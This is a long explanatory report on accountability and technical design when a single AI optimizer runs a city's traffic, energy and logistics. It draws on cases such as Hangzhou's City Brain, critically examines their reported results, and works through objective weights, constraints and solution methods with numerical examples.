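# Accountability when one AI system runs a city's traffic, energy and logistics

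## What it means for one AI system to run several city services

Cities run their traffic signals, electricity, buses, deliveries and ambulances through separate organisations, most of which already rely on software. A joint optimizer is one AI system that chooses actions for several of these services together, using a single set of objectives. No city has yet put all of them under one controller, but researchers have built parts of such a system, mostly in simulation. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space*, a survey of AI for cities, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most studies of AI agents controlling urban infrastructure cover a single system and use simulators, benchmark grids or stored data. Many claims about joint control are therefore inferences from partial cases.

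A hypothetical city is short of both power and road space on the fourth evening of a heat wave. Air conditioners have pushed the substation that feeds the eastern districts close to its limit. Forty electric buses have just returned to a depot on the same substation, and they need to charge before the late service. Delivery firms kept their vans off the road in the afternoon heat, so the vans are now all out at once and clogging the main road past the depot. An ambulance carrying a heatstroke patient has to use that road.

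At the start of July 2026, the US Department of Energy declared an emergency as a heat wave approached a large part of the national grid, according to ABC News' *'Stretched to the limit'* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* that PJM, which operates the country's largest grid, obtained federal authority to curb power temporarily at some data centers and other large customers. The organisation allowed to cut power, the authority that gave permission and the class of customer affected were all known.

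In the imagined city, people would settle the smaller conflicts by telephone. The grid operator might ask the depot to delay charging, and the depot manager might agree to wait half an hour at most. The ambulance dispatcher might ask the traffic control room for a run of green lights. They might handle these requests badly, but each of them could explain the next morning what they did and why.

### The control loop

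A joint optimizer would treat the evening as one calculation and repeat it every few minutes. Its sensors are the meters at the substation, the detectors under the road, the battery readings from the buses and the positions of the vans and the ambulance. These readings have gaps and sometimes disagree, so the software combines them to estimate the city's state, meaning how much load each cable carries, how long each queue is, and how both will probably look in half an hour. It then scores the expected outcome of each possible action with a formula called an objective function, and picks the action with the best score. The actuators, which carry out the action, are the bus chargers, the signal controllers and the routing messages on the van drivers' phones. The sensors then measure the effects, and the loop starts again with this feedback.

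Dong and colleagues propose a second, smaller loop inside this one. Before acting on the street, the agent tries its plan in a simulation and checks the result against the limits it must respect. If the check fails, it plans again. The precaution is sensible, but it can only catch problems the simulation can represent.

An AI system that runs several city services usually has several objectives, which are outcomes it should bring about, such as short waits or few power cuts. It therefore needs weights, the numbers that set how much each outcome counts against the others. Suppose that charging the buses now would force the utility to cut 200 kilowatt-hours from homes, while postponing the charge would make passengers wait an extra 1,500 minutes in total. If a kilowatt-hour cut from a home counts as much as 5 minutes of waiting, charging now counts as 1,000 minutes, which is less than 1,500,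 so the system charges the buses and homes lose power. If it counts as much as 10 minutes, charging now counts as 2,000 minutes, so the system postpones the charge and passengers wait. The only difference between the two cases is the weight, which a person set, perhaps months earlier.

A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, whatever the gain elsewhere. The substation's maximum load is one, and someone could add another that caps how long an ambulance may wait at a signal. If the formula instead gives the ambulance's delay a weight, even a very large one, a long enough queue of bus passengers can still justify delaying the ambulance.

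Two services are coupled when the state of one affects the other. *TrafficClaw* (2026) describes an experimental AI agent for several traffic services in one simulated environment. The agent's instructions list signal timing as something that affects bus scheduling, and require it to settle the signals first. This order works because the listed dependence runs one way. But power and traffic can depend on each other. A power cut can turn off the traffic signals, and the resulting jam can delay the repair crew. Neither service then comes first, which is probably the best technical reason to choose the actions for both together.

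### Four degrees of integration

Cities can connect their services without giving up much control. Arrangements called "platforms" differ greatly in who decides, and they can be divided into four degrees: a shared dashboard, advice to human operators, automatic control of one service, and joint control of several.

A shared dashboard shows data from several services on one screen. The grid operator, the depot manager and the dispatcher still make their own decisions, but they can better see the problems the others face. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) describes conventional smart-city programmes in similar terms, as separate subsystems with analytics that support officials.

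Software that gives advice also shapes the options people choose from. GridOptions, a tool used in an electricity transmission operator's control room, proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool offers several plans, each with a different balance between grid security and the plan's complexity. The operators choose one and carry it out themselves. The tool's designers preferred this to a single recommendation, which an operator can only accept or reject, because they wanted to avoid both blind trust and blanket refusal. The operators still make the decision, but the program selects their options using criteria that someone else wrote.

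When one service is controlled automatically, people set the objective and limits in advance and then monitor the system. Hangzhou's City Brain, for example, adjusts traffic signals without waiting for an official to approve each change. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can interrupt. They accept full automation for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because a person would be too slow.

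A simulation in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) shows how much the choice of goal determines. On a grid of sixteen intersections, a signal controller designed to maximize traffic throughput left pedestrians with a median wait of 90.4 seconds. A simpler plan, which gave pedestrians a walk signal in every cycle and buses priority on one corridor, cut that wait to 55.9 seconds and added 6.0 seconds to the average vehicle's delay. The data are synthetic, so the figures don't predict what would happen on a real street, but they show that choosing throughput as the goal is also a decision about pedestrians, even if the person choosing it never considered them.

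Under joint control, a traffic engineer can no longer set the system's formula by considering traffic alone. The formula now has to weigh a minute at a bus stop against an hour without air conditioning, and no single department has the authority to set that weight. Whoever sets it decides part of what the departments used to negotiate. That may be the mayor's office, a committee, or a vendor employee who needed some number to get the software running.

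Under Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds for large failures and crises, because these require political and ethical judgement. But a heat wave that strains every service at once is also when a joint optimizer would help most. A city that follows the scheme would need to settle its rules for such an event in advance and keep someone on duty with the authority to change them.

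### Who answers to whom

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This definition is narrower and easier to test than the broad use of the word, which can cover almost anything good about government. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can include forced resignation or public disgrace as well as legal penalties. Bovens holds that if there is no prospect of any consequence, the actor is only providing information.

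Cities often publish the optimizer's code or its performance figures. This is transparency, which a forum may need but which does not oblige anyone to answer. They also often consult residents about the weights before launch, which is participation. Bovens values both but distinguishes them from accountability, which comes after the fact.

The software itself cannot be accountable in this sense either. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) apply Bovens's model to algorithms and locate accountability in the relations between developers, regulators and the public. They include the public as a third party because they expect a regulator that deals only with developers to drift towards the developers' view. Residents therefore need a way to challenge the regulator too, usually through the courts.

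Suppose that on the hot evening the optimizer postpones the charging, the late buses run short, and hospital cleaners in the eastern districts cannot get to work. It is hard to identify the actor. The vendor trained the model, the transport department supplied the timetable, the utility supplied the load limits, somebody in the mayor's office approved the weights, and an operator sat at the screen with no particular reason to intervene. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. All four assume that the forum knows which organisation to start with. Here at least four organisations are candidates, and each can truthfully say that it supplied only a part.

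The body that has to explain a failure may also lack the information to do so. The transport department owes the council an explanation for missing buses, but the vendor may hold the only records that show why the chargers stayed off. The vendor could explain, but may owe an explanation only to whoever signed the contract. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues more generally that record-keeping supports accountability when the records help someone give an account to a forum. Logs that the transport department cannot read do little to help it do this. Metcalf and colleagues add that developers do most of the documenting, so they choose what to write down, and have some incentive not to learn about harms for which they could be liable.

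Public bodies usually answer to several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An energy regulator would find that the substation stayed within its limit that evening. A transport committee would find that buses were missing because of a power shortage, which is outside its remit. Each could judge its own service fairly, but neither would examine the trade-off between the two. For joint control to be accountable in Bovens's sense, some forum needs the power to question that trade-off and some actor needs the duty to defend it. The most natural actor is the public body that adopted the shared objective function, with a contract that obliges the vendor to supply the records. A city would have to put this proposed arrangement in place before such an evening occurred.

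### What joint control adds

Automating a single service already raises questions of fairness, safety and blame. Joint control adds trade-offs between services that no department chose. The transport department may approve the weight on waiting time, and the utility may approve the weight on power cuts, each with its own work in mind. When one formula combines these weights, it implies a rate of exchange between buses and air conditioning that neither approved. People who coordinate services by telephone make such trade-offs too and seldom write them down, whereas an outsider can look up a weight. But both the outsider and the official who signs off on the weight still have to work out what it implies on a particular evening.

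Burdens may also fall on the same people repeatedly. Mushkani's simulations include a day of load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. A controller that minimized a weighted cost took 49.7 of the 76.5 megawatt-hours it had to cut from customers with medical or accessibility needs. The published figures imply that this group accounted for only about a quarter of demand. A different rule, which capped the gap between the groups, cut the same total but took 14.2 megawatt-hours from these customers, so the shortage did not require the first result. Mushkani chose a formula that put the group at a disadvantage, so the simulation shows what a careless objective can do, but not how common such objectives are.

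It also covers only electricity. Under joint control, the system could cut all three services at once in a district with small electrical loads, few cars and few parcels, because cuts there would appear to disrupt the least. Separate departments might also neglect that district, but each would follow its own rules, so poor service from one would not automatically mean poor service from the other two. No one has yet been able to measure this in a working city.

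Finally, a shared controller lets failures spread from one service to another through software. They already spread through physical connections, and Sharma and Pursiainen single out electricity and communications as the hubs from which trouble tends to spread. If a faulty meter wrongly reports that the eastern substation is overloaded, a utility working alone might cut some load unnecessarily. A joint optimizer with the same false reading could also stop the bus chargers, send the vans down residential streets and retime the signals for the vans, all within a few minutes and with no fault in any bus, van or signal.

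## What city AI systems control today and what they have achieved

The AI systems that cities run today control far less equipment than a single system would need to manage traffic, energy and logistics together. Most of the systems that act without waiting for a person set traffic signals. The same platforms often include dashboards, alerts and chat assistants under one brand name, so it is hard to tell from the name what the software can control. Most of the published results are increases in car speed, usually measured by the company or public body behind the system.

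### Hangzhou City Brain

Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million people in eastern China, is home to the technology company Alibaba and the best-known urban platform, City Brain. Caprotti and Liu (2020), in *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, reconstructed the platform's early history from interviews with officials, executives and two taxi drivers. The city asked for help with congestion in April 2016, and City Brain officially launched that October. A pilot had begun in the Xiaoshan district in September, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow*. Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing subsidiary, was then offering advice rather than control, in the form of forecasts, recommendations and travel routes.

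The first version of Alibaba's City Brain used data from cameras and traffic lights to adjust signal timings, and could clear a corridor of green lights for an emergency vehicle. It is hard to establish how many signals it controlled. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives 128 intersections over one year. For version 2.0, in 2018, *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, gives over 1,300 traffic lights across 420 square kilometres. Caprotti and Liu put this at about a quarter of the crossroads in three districts, and describe it as an expansion of the sensor network. Some of these signals may only have supplied data, so 1,300 may overstate the number under automatic control. CNN reported that the platform coordinated more than 1,000.

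City Brain also directs people. Version 2.0 sent alerts to the phones of about 200 traffic officers without a human dispatcher. It recognized twelve kinds of incident, including jaywalking and hit-and-runs, and reported more than 2,500 a day with a claimed accuracy of 95%. If accuracy here means the share of reports that were correct, about 125 a day were wrong. A taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that if a camera catches someone walking around the taxi at the wrong moment, the system can wrongly classify the driver as rude to a passenger, which carries a penalty of three licence points and 100 yuan.

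Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* product page advertises software that adjusts bus frequencies, chooses shuttle routes and controls taxi dispatch. If all of that ran in one city, it would be a joint optimizer for passenger transport. But *Urban AI in China* (Marvin, While and colleagues, 2022) found that cities pick functions according to their priorities and budgets. Kuala Lumpur, for example, asked for a version limited to traffic, planning and the environment.

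The city and Alibaba have used the label "City Brain 3.0" more than once, which has caused further confusion. Caprotti and Liu describe a version 3.0 from June 2020 that modelled emergencies such as typhoons and suggested responses. China Daily's *Big data improves travel in Hangzhou* (2020) reports that Alibaba Cloud released the core technology for a version 3.0 that September. On 31 March 2025, the city launched City Brain 3.0 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model.

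Most of the functions described in the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) are chat assistants. A virtual police officer guides residents through household registration, another assistant handles medical insurance, and a third, which advises on sleep disorders, had served 1.8 million users. A separate monitoring tool had issued 2,434 risk alerts for geological survey projects. None of these tools controls traffic signals or the power supply, and the announcement doesn't mention traffic lights. The city's signal controller may well have kept running and improving, but the launch is not evidence that a language model now controls Hangzhou's traffic.

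The division of work between the city and the company is clearer than the division of ownership. Hangzhou created a data administration in 2017 to manage the city's data and advance City Brain. Seven transport department employees worked on the design, and one official told Caprotti and Liu that users requested figures and indices, which Alibaba built. By the end of 2018 the platform was running in 15 other Chinese cities and in Kuala Lumpur, and one interviewee regarded these sales as Alibaba's own business.

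Alibaba appears to have kept the rights to the software, while the city kept control of its departments' data, which a 2020 regulation requires the departments to share. This is an inference from how the parties behaved, since no contract terms directly support it. If it is right, an outside auditor would need the cooperation of both Alibaba and the city.

### Other cities and other services

Pittsburgh's Surtrac system controls traffic signals directly, without a central controller. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave each intersection its own scheduler, which sets green times based on approaching vehicles. It then sends neighbouring intersections a forecast of the traffic heading their way, which their schedulers use to set their own green times. In a 2012 pilot at nine intersections, the researchers drove test cars along set routes under the old timing plans and again under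 Surtrac. Travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. The researchers were evaluating their own system in a small area, but because they repeated the same routes, the comparison is easier to interpret than most of the figures from China. The test drives measured only car journeys, so they could not show whether pedestrians waited longer.

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction, and suggests new signal timings that city engineers can adopt or ignore. In Seattle, the analysis indicated that better timing could cut stops by about 30% and carbon dioxide emissions by about 10%, according to *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report published by the UN's agency for cities (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). These figures are estimates. Measuring the actual effect would require comparing the same junctions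 before and after engineers changed the timings, preferably alongside similar junctions left unchanged.

Singapore's Punggol Digital District, a business and university quarter, has an operating platform that connects building systems such as air conditioning, lifts and security, and lets equipment from different suppliers exchange data and commands. Joint control would need connections like these, but the connections alone do not make trade-offs between services. Singapore's transport authority also runs the traffic signals through a separate system. Lusail, a planned city north of Doha in Qatar, has a command centre that monitors its infrastructure in one place, which is closer to a shared dashboard than to joint control.

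Automated systems in energy and logistics have also produced measured results, though companies run most of them for their own purposes, as they do robotaxi fleets. In 2022 Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls firm Trane reported live tests of a learning system that ran the cooling plants at two commercial facilities. It used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other.

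In logistics, the delivery company UPS uses software called ORION to choose the order of its drivers' stops. UPS credits it with saving about 100 million miles of driving a year compared with its earlier way of planning routes. Drivers still do the driving, but the company expects them to follow ORION's detailed advice. That figure doesn't include effects on anyone outside the business. A shorter van route can still run down a congested street at the worst hour. Similarly, a building can use less energy overall without using less when the local grid is short of power.

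### How well Hangzhou's figures hold up

Alibaba declared City Brain a success as early as 2017, citing a 15.3% increase in average travel speed as one of its main results. Sources differ on what this figure measures. Kazinform applies it to the speed of cars on roads with the 128 controlled intersections. *Free Flowing* (Li, 2019), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, applies it to the "fluidity" of traffic in a passage about lights at expressway entrances, half of which City Brain then controlled. BestHub's *How AI‑Powered City Brains Are Transforming Urban Governance* reports a 15.3% reduction in travel time at 128 intersections.

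Over a fixed distance, if speed rises by a fraction *s*, travel time falls by *s* / (1 + *s*). A 15.3% increase in speed therefore cuts travel time by 13.3%, while a 15.3% cut in travel time would require an 18.1% increase in speed. At least one of the accounts must be misstating what the 15.3% figure measures. The version about speed at 128 intersections is the most plausible, because it fits Alibaba's claim and the scale of the early trial.

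Even that version leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. It does not give the dates or times of day of the two measurements, or compare the results with similar roads that City Brain did not control. Without such a comparison, a school holiday or a new metro line could account for some of the gain. Traffic lights at expressway entrances can also keep the expressway moving by holding cars on the ramp, which makes those drivers wait longer. If the measurement covers only the expressway, it misses their delay. The published speed figures also cover only vehicles, with no separate result for bus passengers or pedestrians.

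The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) credits the system with saving drivers 4.6 minutes on the 22-kilometre Shangtang elevated road. The proportion saved depends on how long the trip took before. It would be about 10% if drivers previously travelled at 30 kilometres an hour and took 44 minutes, or about 21% if they travelled at 60 kilometres an hour and took 22 minutes.

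Hangzhou's fall in a national congestion ranking, from 5th place in 2016 to 57th in 2018, has been repeated even more widely than the speed figure. Marvin and colleagues trace it to data from AutoNavi, a digital map that Alibaba owns. The data may be sound, but they come from the company that sold the system. Alibaba's explanation for the fall came to look more like an independent finding each time it was repeated. CNN reported that Alibaba credited City Brain. Li credited the fall "in large part" to City Brain, and by 2020, as Caprotti and Liu note, Atha and colleagues had presented it to a US congressional commission as a result of the system.

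A congestion ranking is also a poor measure of one system's effect, because a city can drop down the list when traffic elsewhere gets worse. Hangzhou's fall could reflect a large improvement, or a small one combined with rapid traffic growth in other cities. Telling these apart would require congestion figures for Hangzhou and for comparable cities that did not adopt City Brain.

Wang and colleagues make a more modest claim about the longer period, reporting that Hangzhou's congestion index stayed largely unchanged over nearly a decade while the number of registered cars grew by 65%. Jian Wang, the principal author, founded Alibaba Cloud and was City Brain's chief architect, so this account also comes from the people who built the system.

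Steady congestion despite 65% more registered cars may be a smaller achievement than it appears, because peak traffic may have grown much less than registrations. According to the same report, registrations should not be used to measure traffic. When Hangzhou had about 3 million registered cars, City Brain counted only about 300,000 on the road at peak times.

The city also built new rail lines and expressways in those years. According to the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *全国城市交通工作现场会在杭州召开* (2024), Hangzhou invested more than 500 billion yuan in transport over about five years, and now has 516 kilometres of urban rail and 512 kilometres of expressway. New metro lines take some drivers off the road, and new expressways give the rest more space. City Brain probably helped too, since adjusting signals to live traffic has worked elsewhere, but no published comparison separates its effect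 from that of the new rail and roads.

### Tongzhou, Shanghai and Nanchang

Tongzhou, a district that Beijing is developing as its secondary centre, replaced fixed signal timings with a system that has three modes. Off-peak, each junction adjusts its own lights. As the peak approaches, the system coordinates short stretches of road so that a driver who has stopped once can pass through three or four junctions without stopping again. At the peak, it adjusts all the lights in an area together and diverts traffic around its edge.

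Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) report in *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* that average vehicle speed within the city rose by 15.6% and average travel time on main urban roads fell by 32.5%. The wording suggests that the two figures cover different sets of roads. If they covered the same trips, they would contradict each other, because a 15.6% increase in speed cuts travel time by only about 13.5%.

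That would mean the main roads improved much more than the average, as one would expect if they received the longest green lights. It would still be unclear how the smaller roads did, and whether the drivers sent around the edge at peak times had longer trips. The web page summary of *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, published by the UN smart-city initiative U4SSC, gives the two percentages side by side without distinguishing "within the city" from "main urban roads", so a reader could easily take them for two measures of the same improvement.

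Two of the four people who led the case study work for Beijing municipal bodies. The study uses data from the internet and from the traffic authority's own equipment, but gives no dates for the baseline and no results for buses, pedestrians or cyclists. It acknowledges weaknesses in the completeness and accuracy of the data, and in the system's response to unusual situations.

At the corner of Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road in Shanghai, an AI system lengthened the east-west green phase and shortened the north-south one. According to the Shanghai government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025), average speed rose by 14.4% and stops per vehicle fell by 10.6%, even though 3.3% more traffic passed through. The improvement therefore wasn't due to fewer cars. But the average combines drivers who gained green time with drivers who lost it. If most of the traffic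 runs east to west, the average can improve while everyone on the north-south road waits longer. That may be a fair exchange, but judging it requires separate figures for the two directions.

Shanghai's police have since reported that average speed rose 12.9% at 360 intersections, according to the Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). The larger number of intersections makes it less likely that one unusual location produced the result. But the figure is still an average reported by the operator, and a comparison group would make the evidence stronger.

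Nanchang, a city of more than 5 million people, used City Brain to support lifting the licence-plate driving restrictions it had enforced since 2009. The restrictions ended in December 2020. Wang and colleagues report that average speed rose from 31.9 kilometres an hour in 2019 to 38.0 in 2022, while the number of cars grew by 26.5%. Over the same period the congestion index fell only slightly, from 1.31 to 1.27.

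The 2019 and 2022 figures are hard to reconcile. A congestion index is commonly the ratio between actual travel time and travel time on empty roads. If Nanchang's index works this way, the figures imply an empty-road speed of about 42 kilometres an hour in 2019 and 48 in 2022. Better signal timing in traffic should not make an empty road 15% faster. If the empty-road speed had stayed at 42, a rise in actual speed to 38.0 kilometres an hour would have lowered the index to about 1.10. The measured network may have changed, perhaps by adding more fast roads, or the two indicators may cover different roads. China also still had pandemic restrictions in 2022, which could have reduced traffic. Nanchang did show that a city could drop its driving restrictions without an obvious collapse in traffic flow. But the figures are weak support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that smart governance achieved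 the improvement without new roads.

### A hundred cities in simulation

A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* gives the largest estimate of what such systems could do. It found that signals that respond to live traffic in China's 100 most congested cities could shorten trips by 11% at peak times and 8% off-peak, and save up to 31.73 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. These figures come from simulations, as Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025) notes, although Wang and colleagues present the peak result as if the signals had already cut travel times in those cities.

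The researchers took street layouts from a public map, populations and baseline emissions from an urban database, and actual traffic speeds from one week in November 2022, but they generated the trips artificially. They assigned more trips between populous zones of each city and fewer between distant ones, then adjusted this demand until the simulated average speed was close to the observed one. This is a reasonable way to model 100 cities, but matching a city's average speed does not guarantee that simulated queues form on the same streets as real ones.

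The simulated signals used a standard formula for the length of a cycle, meaning the time it takes for every direction to have its turn:

*C* = (1.5*L* + 5) / (1 − *Y*)

*L* is the time lost in each cycle while traffic starts and stops, and *Y* is the sum of the shares of the junction's capacity that the busiest stream in each phase needs. With four phases and five seconds lost in each, *L* is 20 seconds, so the cycle lasts 70 seconds if *Y* is 0.5 and 175 seconds if *Y* is 0.8. The controller then divides the green time in proportion to vehicle demand.

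The fixed and adaptive signals in the comparison used the same formula. The fixed signals applied it to historical traffic counts, with a new plan every 15 minutes, while the adaptive signals used counts from the cycle that had just ended. The simulated gain therefore came from fresher information about vehicles. The formula does not include pedestrians. Someone who just misses the walk signal in a 175-second cycle could wait more than two minutes, and the study's measure of trip time would not include that wait. The researchers call for further work on pedestrians and cyclists.

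The baseline probably inflates the result for cities that already had adaptive signals, because every downtown signal in the business-as-usual case followed a preset plan. Hangzhou was one of the cities in the study, and City Brain had been adjusting some of the city's signals for about six years by the time the speeds were observed.

The researchers estimated the carbon reduction of 31.73 million tonnes from the simulation rather than measuring it. They used an existing model of how emissions per kilometre change with average speed, then applied the simulated percentage change to transport emissions from 2015. The calculation leaves out induced traffic, the additional driving that often follows when roads become faster, which the researchers acknowledge could offset some of the benefit. The 11% and 8% are best read as estimates of what better timing could achieve if the number of trips stayed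 the same. They are useful for deciding where to run a trial, but a trial would still be needed to measure how people respond.

### How close any city has come to joint control

No documented city has one optimizer controlling traffic, energy and logistics together. Hangzhou has connected the most services. Data from more than 50 departments passes through a central system, which the city has used for traffic, parking payments, business services and tourism. Services can share data this way without sharing an objective function.

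The green corridor for ambulances is perhaps the closest thing to joint control in regular use. It connects emergency dispatch to the traffic signals, so a decision in dispatch immediately changes the signals. Alibaba told CNN that emergency vehicles now reach the scene in half the time, while Li reports that ambulances can bring a patient to hospital in half the time the authorities require. A city whose ambulances were already fast could meet the second standard without improving. The corridor avoids a difficult trade-off because the city has decided in advance that the ambulance goes first.

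Power and deliveries could not be ranked so simply, because which should come first depends on the circumstances. Wang and colleagues list coordinating transport and energy to optimize charging networks as a step for cities to take once individual applications work. In the future, they expect buildings to adjust their energy use to the needs of the grid and traffic signals to respond to traffic across the whole city. City Brain's founder, who has more reason than most to announce that joint control has arrived, also describes it as something still to be built.

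## How one system optimizes traffic, energy and deliveries together

A joint optimizer solves one problem for all the services it runs. For electric buses (1), delivery vans (2) and homes (3), the problem looks like this:

minimize *w*₁*C*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*C*₂(*x*₂) + *w*₃*C*₃(*x*₃)

subject to *x*₁ in *X*₁, *x*₂ in *X*₂ and *x*₃ in *X*₃,

and *a*₁(*x*₁) + *a*₂(*x*₂) + *a*₃(*x*₃) ≤ *b*

Each *x* is one service's plan for the coming hours, such as which buses charge in each quarter of an hour. *C* measures the burden that plan puts on the people who depend on the service, in units such as minutes of waiting or kilowatt-hours cut. The weight *w* converts those units into a common one. *X* is the set of plans the service could carry out on its own. For example, a depot with 20 chargers cannot charge 40 buses at once.

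The last line links the services through a resource they share. In it, *a*(*x*) is the amount of the resource a plan uses, and *b* is the amount available. The resource could be the capacity of a feeder, the cable that carries power from a substation to a district, if it supplies both bus chargers and homes. A real system would need a line like this for every shared feeder and road at every time step. Without these lines, each service could solve its part separately and get the same answer, so joint optimization would add nothing.

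Some links do not fit that form. If a power cut turns off the traffic signals, drivers' delay depends on the power plan as well as the traffic plan. The formula then needs a delay term that depends on both plans, which makes the problem harder to divide.

*On the interaction between Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand systems and the power network* (Rossi, Iglesias and colleagues, 2017) sets out a single formula for optimizing a hypothetical fleet of electric self-driving taxis together with the Texas grid. The formula adds up passengers' travel time, the cost of driving the vehicles, battery wear and the cost of generating electricity. It values travel time at $24.40 an hour, a figure from US transport guidelines.

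### Sharing 10 megawatts

Suppose a feeder can carry 10 megawatts (MW) for the next hour, but the buses need 4 MW, the vans 3 and the homes 5. The system has to cut 2 MW. After weighting, each megawatt cut adds 300 penalty points if it comes from the buses, 200 if it comes from the vans and 120 if it comes from the homes. The total penalty is lowest, at 240 points, when the homes take the whole cut, so they get 3 MW while the buses and vans get all the power they need.

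If the feeder could carry 11 MW, the system would cut only 1 MW from the homes and save 120 points. That saving is the shadow price of the feeder's limit, the amount the best achievable score would improve if the limit were 1 MW higher. In an example from Queen Mary University of London lecture notes, the shadow price of a raw material is the most a factory would pay for one more unit of it. The feeder limit's shadow price falls to zero once the feeder can carry all 12 MW. It also depends on the weights, so the 120 points do not measure what a household would pay to keep its air conditioning on.

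If the homes' figure rises from 120 to 220, cutting the vans' power adds the fewest points to the total. The vans then lose 2 of their 3 MW, the homes lose nothing, and the shadow price rises to 200. The switch happens abruptly when the homes' figure passes 200. At 199, the homes take the whole cut and the total is 398 points, while at 201 the vans take it and the total is 400. Someone who monitored only the total would see a change of half a percent and could easily miss that the whole cut had moved from the homes to the vans. At exactly 200, the two outcomes score the same, and the choice between them depends on some arbitrary detail of the software.

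The whole burden moves at once because the example assigns the same penalty to every megawatt a group loses. In practice, the first cut might only make homes a little warmer, while a deeper one would turn off refrigerators. If the penalty instead rose by 100 points for each megawatt a group had already lost, the system would start from the original figures and take 1.4 MW from the homes and 0.6 MW from the vans. At that split, a further cut would carry a penalty of 260 points per megawatt in either place. Adding one point to the homes' starting figure would then shift only 5 kW of the cut from the homes to the vans. A city worried about sudden reversals therefore has a technical reason to use rising penalties, which also describe hardship better.

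The city could also add a constraint, such as a cap of 1 MW on the power homes may lose. With the original fixed costs, the homes and the vans would then lose 1 MW each, and the total would rise from 240 points to 320. The cap has a shadow price of 80 points, the amount the total would fall if homes could lose one more megawatt. An official can then see how much the cap adds to the total under the formula's weights, though how to choose those weights is a separate question.

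### Three ways to solve the problem

Model predictive control adds planning ahead to the usual loop of measuring and acting. In each cycle, the software forecasts demand and computes the best plan for the next few hours, but carries out only the first step before planning again. In a simulation of Dallas–Fort Worth, Rossi and colleagues planned four hours ahead and recalculated every five minutes. Each calculation took about a minute on average and at most 162 seconds.

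This method gives an auditor the most to inspect because its weights, limits and forecasts are explicit. Many solvers can also report each limit's shadow price, which is how much the objective would improve if that limit were relaxed slightly. If the operator saves the forecasts and measurements as they stood at the time, the auditor can rerun the optimization for a particular evening with a different weight and see who would have lost power instead.

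The auditor should also check whether the limits are absolute. The taxi controller in the Dallas simulation has to produce a plan even when it cannot serve everyone, so it can drop passengers' trips, with a large penalty in its formula. The simulation similarly assigns a cost of $6,000 to each megawatt-hour of disconnected load. Engineers have a good reason to do this, since a program that returns no plan is useless in an emergency. But a limit that the software can break by accepting a penalty is only a large weight, so the software may still cut a service that the city believes it has guaranteed.

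Reinforcement learning does most of the computation before the system is put to use. During training, the software tries actions in a simulator and receives a score, called a reward, for the results. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The trained policy can then respond almost immediately because it doesn't have to solve the whole problem again.

An auditor can read the reward function, examine the simulator and run the policy on test cases. But the policy is often a large neural network, which does not produce a list of rejected plans or a shadow price for each limit. To find out why homes lost power one evening, the auditor would have to change the inputs one at a time and see how the policy's decisions change. The reward may also omit something important. Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning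 for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging*, found that existing methods for charging electric vehicles often disregard the grid's physical limits. They built a model of power flows into the training and rewarded the software for keeping voltage within bounds.

A learned controller does not always outperform a simple rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to steady the voltage on a standard test network using parked vehicles' batteries. In normal conditions it performed about as well as a conventional controller that follows a fixed response to voltage. Under severe overload its voltage recovery was within 10% of the conventional controller's, while it gave priority to keeping vehicles charged and available. That priority may be worth having, but a city that adopted the learned controller would give up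 a rule that engineers can quickly read.

Decomposition splits the problem among separate controllers, which exchange either prices or limits until their plans are compatible. With prices, a coordinator posts a price per megawatt and each controller chooses how much to take. On the example feeder, at a price of 100 points, every controller takes all it needs because going without would cost more, and total demand is 12 MW. At 130 points, the homes' controller takes nothing and total demand drops to 7 MW. The coordinator raises the price when demand is above 10 MW and lowers it when demand is below, which brings the price close to the shadow price of 120 points.

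The method then gets stuck. At exactly 120 points, the homes' controller is equally well off with 5 MW, none or anything in between, so it has no reason to take the 3 MW that are left. Boyd warns in lecture slides for a Stanford engineering course that prices can settle even though the quantities still do not match. The problem is solved if each further cut costs more than the last, or if a coordinator fixes the final quantities directly.

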